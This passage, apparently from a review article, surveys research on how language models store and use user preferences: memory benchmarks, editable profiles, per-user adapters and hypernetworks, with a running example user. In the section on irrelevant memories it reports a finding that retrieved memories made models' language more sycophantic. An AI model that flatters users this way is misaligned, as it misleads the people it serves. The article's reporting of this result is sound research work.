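| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

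After 10 turns, the reminder helped all three models, so they could find the preference but usually didn't apply it unless reminded. After 300 turns, it helped only o1-preview, which reasons before it answers. These models date from 2024. Software can avoid much of the problem by placing a profile next to each new question.

Even with reminders, some models described the preference correctly and then recommended something that went against it. Ruth may therefore get a blunt answer even after the model writes that it will be gentle.

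When Zhao and colleagues added an earlier statement that contradicted the preference they were testing, models followed the later preference more often than when it appeared alone. The researchers suggest that several statements together draw more attention to preferences. But the order of the conversation showed which statement was newer. A profile containing both "Be blunt" and "Use a gentle tone" doesn't show this unless its entries have dates.

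### Newer models and changing preferences

A series of benchmarks called PersonaMem tests whether models can keep track of a person over many conversations. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025) introduced the first, which had 20 invented people with histories of up to a million tokens. One test checked whether a model recognised someone's latest preference. For *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built 200 synthetic users from more than a million records of real social media activity. They compared models that read a user's whole history with models that read a short text memory that the system wrote and updated.

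GPT-5.5 scored 80% on questions about changed preferences with the text memory and 73% with the full history, although the memory used about a ninetieth as many tokens. A good summary can therefore work better than the raw record. GPT-5.5 scored 57% on the same questions with Mem0, a commercial system that retrieves separate memories. Across all the benchmark's tasks, the best system, Claude Opus 4.8 with tools for searching the history, scored only 54%.

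*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) makes changes in preference harder to notice. Its simulated users mention a life event, such as becoming a chief executive, without saying that it has changed what they want. Each question has five possible answers, and when a preference has changed, one of the wrong answers fits the old preference. All 25 models chose that answer more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 53% of the time, and ten models did worse than guessing. The researchers deliberately made the benchmark hard by keeping only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the history.

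Showing two of the newest models only the relevant conversations didn't help them. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised their accuracy by 11 to 22 percentage points. Ruth's edit provides that kind of sentence, so this result is good evidence for letting people correct a profile themselves instead of relying on the system to notice a change.

Such changes are common enough to matter. In a 13-week study for the same benchmark, 160 people rated six preferences related to an event they had planned, once before it and again two weeks later. For about one event in six, at least two of the ratings changed by three or more points on a seven-point scale.

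### Entries that apply too widely

A profile entry can be true but not apply to a particular question. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 1,227 pairs of cases. Each pair kept the preference and the request the same and changed only the situation, so that the preference should guide the answer in only one of the two cases.

The models handled both situations correctly in 24% to 66% of pairs when they chose from four prepared replies, but in only 4% to 18% when they wrote their own answers. The usual mistake was to apply the preference in both situations, which happened in 71% to 92% of pairs.

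In one benchmark case, a user drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee but has just enough credit for the self-service urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the urn coffee when picking from prepared replies, but when writing its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later. Some people with that preference would agree with this advice, so the failure rate partly reflects the benchmark's assumptions about when a preference should be set aside. The scoring is also strict, because even an implicit use of the preference counts as a failure.

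Reducing the number of stored preferences from 16 to 5 didn't consistently help. Telling Opus 5 to consider whether a preference applies separately from whether it is true reduced its mistaken use of preferences from 11.5% to 3.6% when it chose from prepared replies, but such instructions had less effect on answers written from scratch. If Ruth wants a gentle tone only for answers she forwards, it would be safer for the software to leave that preference out of other prompts than to rely on the model to ignore it.

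An editable profile relies on the software to select entries well. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that memory systems retrieve memories even when they are completely irrelevant, and that models then pay more attention to them than to the user's question. Memories also made the models' language more sycophantic.

Models can also confuse one person's preferences with another's. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that models tested on an earlier version of PersonaMem identified users' own preferences 42% of the time, but succeeded only 17.5% of the time when they had to distinguish other people's preferences from the user's.

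A model can also act on assumptions that the profile doesn't contain. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) gave 12 models a few facts about each of 150 invented people and asked them to write personalised content. Between 35% and 49% of the personalised claims went further than the facts justified. If Ruth likes short answers, a model might infer that she is impatient or an expert. She can't delete an assumption that isn't written anywhere, but she could add an entry that contradicts it.

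### Preferences that people can't write down

The best argument for training weights is that people can't describe many of their preferences. Ruth may know at once that a sentence is wrong without being able to explain why. Her choices and edits are evidence of these preferences, and training can use that evidence without anyone having to put the preferences into words.

In *Guardian Angels*, the essayist Gwern (2025) proposes going much further by training a model continually on one person's writing, messages and corrections until it can act as that person would. Gwern dismisses current memory features as simple notes about facts such as where someone lives. Gwern argues that examples in a prompt mostly help a model find a kind of answer it has already learned, so even 100,000 tokens of Gwern's prose won't make a chatbot write like Gwern. Correcting a model with fixed weights also teaches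 it nothing permanent. The user can add another instruction, but it takes up space in the prompt and may have unwanted effects.

Much of this argument rests on one prolific writer's experience. The essay also describes a prototype but reports no results from it, though the argument doesn't depend on the prototype. Gwern judged that GPT-3 imitated Gwern better in 2020 than the far more capable GPT-5.5 Pro did in 2026. If that is right, greater intelligence and more examples aren't enough to reproduce a personal style.

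Gwern also suggests that major differences in personality and moral values may amount to only kilobits of information, or thousands of yes-or-no answers. English text carries roughly one bit per letter, by Claude Shannon's estimate, so a 200-word profile holds about a thousand bits. A few pages might have room for those differences, if someone could find the right words. Gwern's estimate doesn't cover prose style, which may need more. Gwern's plan combines training with a written profile of the user and a style manual.

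*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen et al., 2025) measures how much information is lost when a model turns a person's behaviour into text. One model compressed a person's past ratings into a description of their values, and another used that description to predict further ratings. The descriptions kept more than 70% of the useful information in the original ratings and were more informative than demographic facts. The lost information might include the preferences that are hard to put into words.

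Ruth doesn't have to find the words herself, however, because a system can suggest them. *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) describes PREFINE, a method that proposes a hypothesis about the user's preferences after each session and keeps it in a memory that it can revise later. A product could show such a hypothesis to Ruth before using it: "You chose the answer with fewer adjectives in 24 of 30 pairs. Add 'Use fewer adjectives'?" She can tell whether the rule is right even if she might never have written it herself.

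Her approval would be weak evidence if the system showed her only the proposed entry, because language models can produce a plausible explanation for almost any choice. It would be better to show her two new answers, one written with the entry and one without, and ask which she prefers. That would test the entry's effect as well as its wording. For a preference that no sentence captures, such as the rhythm of her prose, she could approve samples of writing.

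Learning only from behaviour is also a problem because people don't always want what they choose. A reader discussing *Guardian Angels* on the forum LessWrong asked whether such a system should help someone addicted to online sports betting find better odds. A model trained on that person's choices might learn to help, but a profile could contain an instruction to refuse.

### What adapters and retrieval each store well

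*Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (Deng, 2026) compared training a private adapter on each user's history with retrieving five text passages from that history for each question. The main experiments used Qwen3-4B, a small model.

To test style, Deng measured how well the model predicted new text by 50 writers. On average, the adapters made each token about 60% more probable, while retrieval made it 6% more probable. This supports Gwern's view that examples in a prompt do little for style. But the adapters' advantage almost disappeared on Llama 3.1 8B, so it may depend on the base model.

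Deng tested facts with questions about 50 invented people. Some were about facts in a person's history, such as which city they live in. Others were about facts missing from it, such as an allergy they had never mentioned, and the right answer was that it hadn't come up.

| System | Correct when the fact was there | Correct when it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 3% | 10% |
| Retrieval, told to admit gaps | 35% | 99% |
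| Adapter | 74% | 9% |
| Adapter, told to admit gaps | 71% | 53% |

The adapters recalled facts better, although the paper's introduction gives their score as 56% rather than 74%. When a fact was missing, they usually led the model to invent a plausible one. The model also did badly with no history, so the adapters may not have created this problem, but they gave the model no reliable way to detect that a fact was missing. Telling it to say when it lacked a fact helped with only about half of these questions. When Deng removed the adapters' changes from one part of the upper layers, correct answers about missing facts rose by 33 points but recall fell by 20, so some of the same weights were responsible for both recalling facts and inventing them.

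Retrieval's 99% on missing facts is not very impressive, because a system that always answered "no" would score 100%. The retrieval system also failed on nearly two thirds of the facts that were present. Each history had only 30 turns, so a current model could read it in full instead of relying on five passages.

The results on real product ratings are harder to trust. The adapters predicted 32% of ratings correctly, while always guessing the most common rating would have been right 60% of the time. Deng reports that accuracy rose to 100% when the model could output only the digits 1 to 5. No method should predict people's opinions perfectly, so the test with restricted output probably has a flaw.

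The experiments suggest keeping facts in text and using an adapter, if at all, for style. Ruth could then check a stored deadline or name, while the adapter handled habits of phrasing that she can't describe. But if she changed the written entry to "Use a gentle tone", an adapter trained on her old choices would still favour blunt phrasing. The edit test would show whether the entry or the adapter had the stronger effect, and the company might have to retrain the adapter.

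### Training a shared model to use profiles

Developers can avoid that conflict by keeping all personal information in text and training one shared model to use it well. PRISM-X didn't test pooled training combined with a written profile, but two other projects trained shared models to use information about the user provided in the prompt.

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Mistral model on 80% of PrefEval's topics and tested it on the rest. It followed preferences better without any reminder than the original model did with retrieval. Training on conversations with 10 unrelated turns between the preference and the question also helped when there were 70 such turns. The model had therefore learned something general about using preferences, rather than the preferences of particular people.

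In *PersonaMem-v2*, Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B both to write a profile and to use it. The model reads a long history in chunks, updates a memory of about 2,000 tokens after each chunk, and then answers a question from the memory alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the model when its answer suits the user, so it learns what is worth recording.

| System | Multiple choice | Written answers |
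|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat, full history | 46% | 46% |
| Trained Qwen3-4B, full history | 54% | 56% |
| Trained Qwen3-4B, text memory | 55% | 61% |

The small model was trained on 18,000 similar questions, which gave it an advantage over GPT-5-Chat. The comparison between the two trained versions is fairer, and it shows that this kind of readable memory can replace a history 16 times as long without lowering accuracy. The researchers note that users could correct the memory, but they didn't measure the effect of corrections. This design would suit Ruth well, because there would be no adapter trained on her old choices to counteract her corrections to the text.

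### Turning an edited profile into an adapter

Another combination uses the hypernetworks described earlier, which can generate a new adapter whenever Ruth edits her profile. This gives her control only if the adapter reproduces the profile accurately.

Derehag tested this with Doc-to-LoRA, a hypernetwork that turns a document into an adapter, by comparing a model using the adapter with the same model reading the document as text. On questions about a single passage, Gemma 2 2B scored 0.88 with the text and 0.76 with the adapter, where 1 means every answer matches the reference. When the model answered correctly from the text but not from the adapter, 46% of its wrong answers were correct answers to other questions about the passage.

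The same kind of error could occur with a profile. If Ruth asked for blunt answers for herself and gentle ones for her colleagues, an adapter might contain both preferences but apply them to the wrong people. Her profile would still be correct, so reading it wouldn't reveal the mistake. A tester could find it by asking the model the same questions twice, once with the adapter and once with the profile in its prompt.

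If each entry were stored as a separate adapter, the company could replace one without touching the others. But Doc-to-LoRA adds the adapters together, and accuracy fell sharply as Derehag added adapters for unrelated documents. Reducing the strength of each adapter recovered only part of the loss. When the model read the same documents as text, its accuracy stayed fairly stable.

Derehag then tried the method on MidBrain's memories of the users in PersonaMem-v2. Compiling each user's consolidated memory into a single adapter gave 39.1% accuracy, compared with 39.0% when the model read that memory as text. Both versions also received the same retrieved episodes as text, so the similar scores don't show that the adapter preserved every entry. Because the episodes stayed as text, the adapter saved only a modest number of tokens. Whether it made the system faster depended on the model and on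 how many requests the server processed at once.
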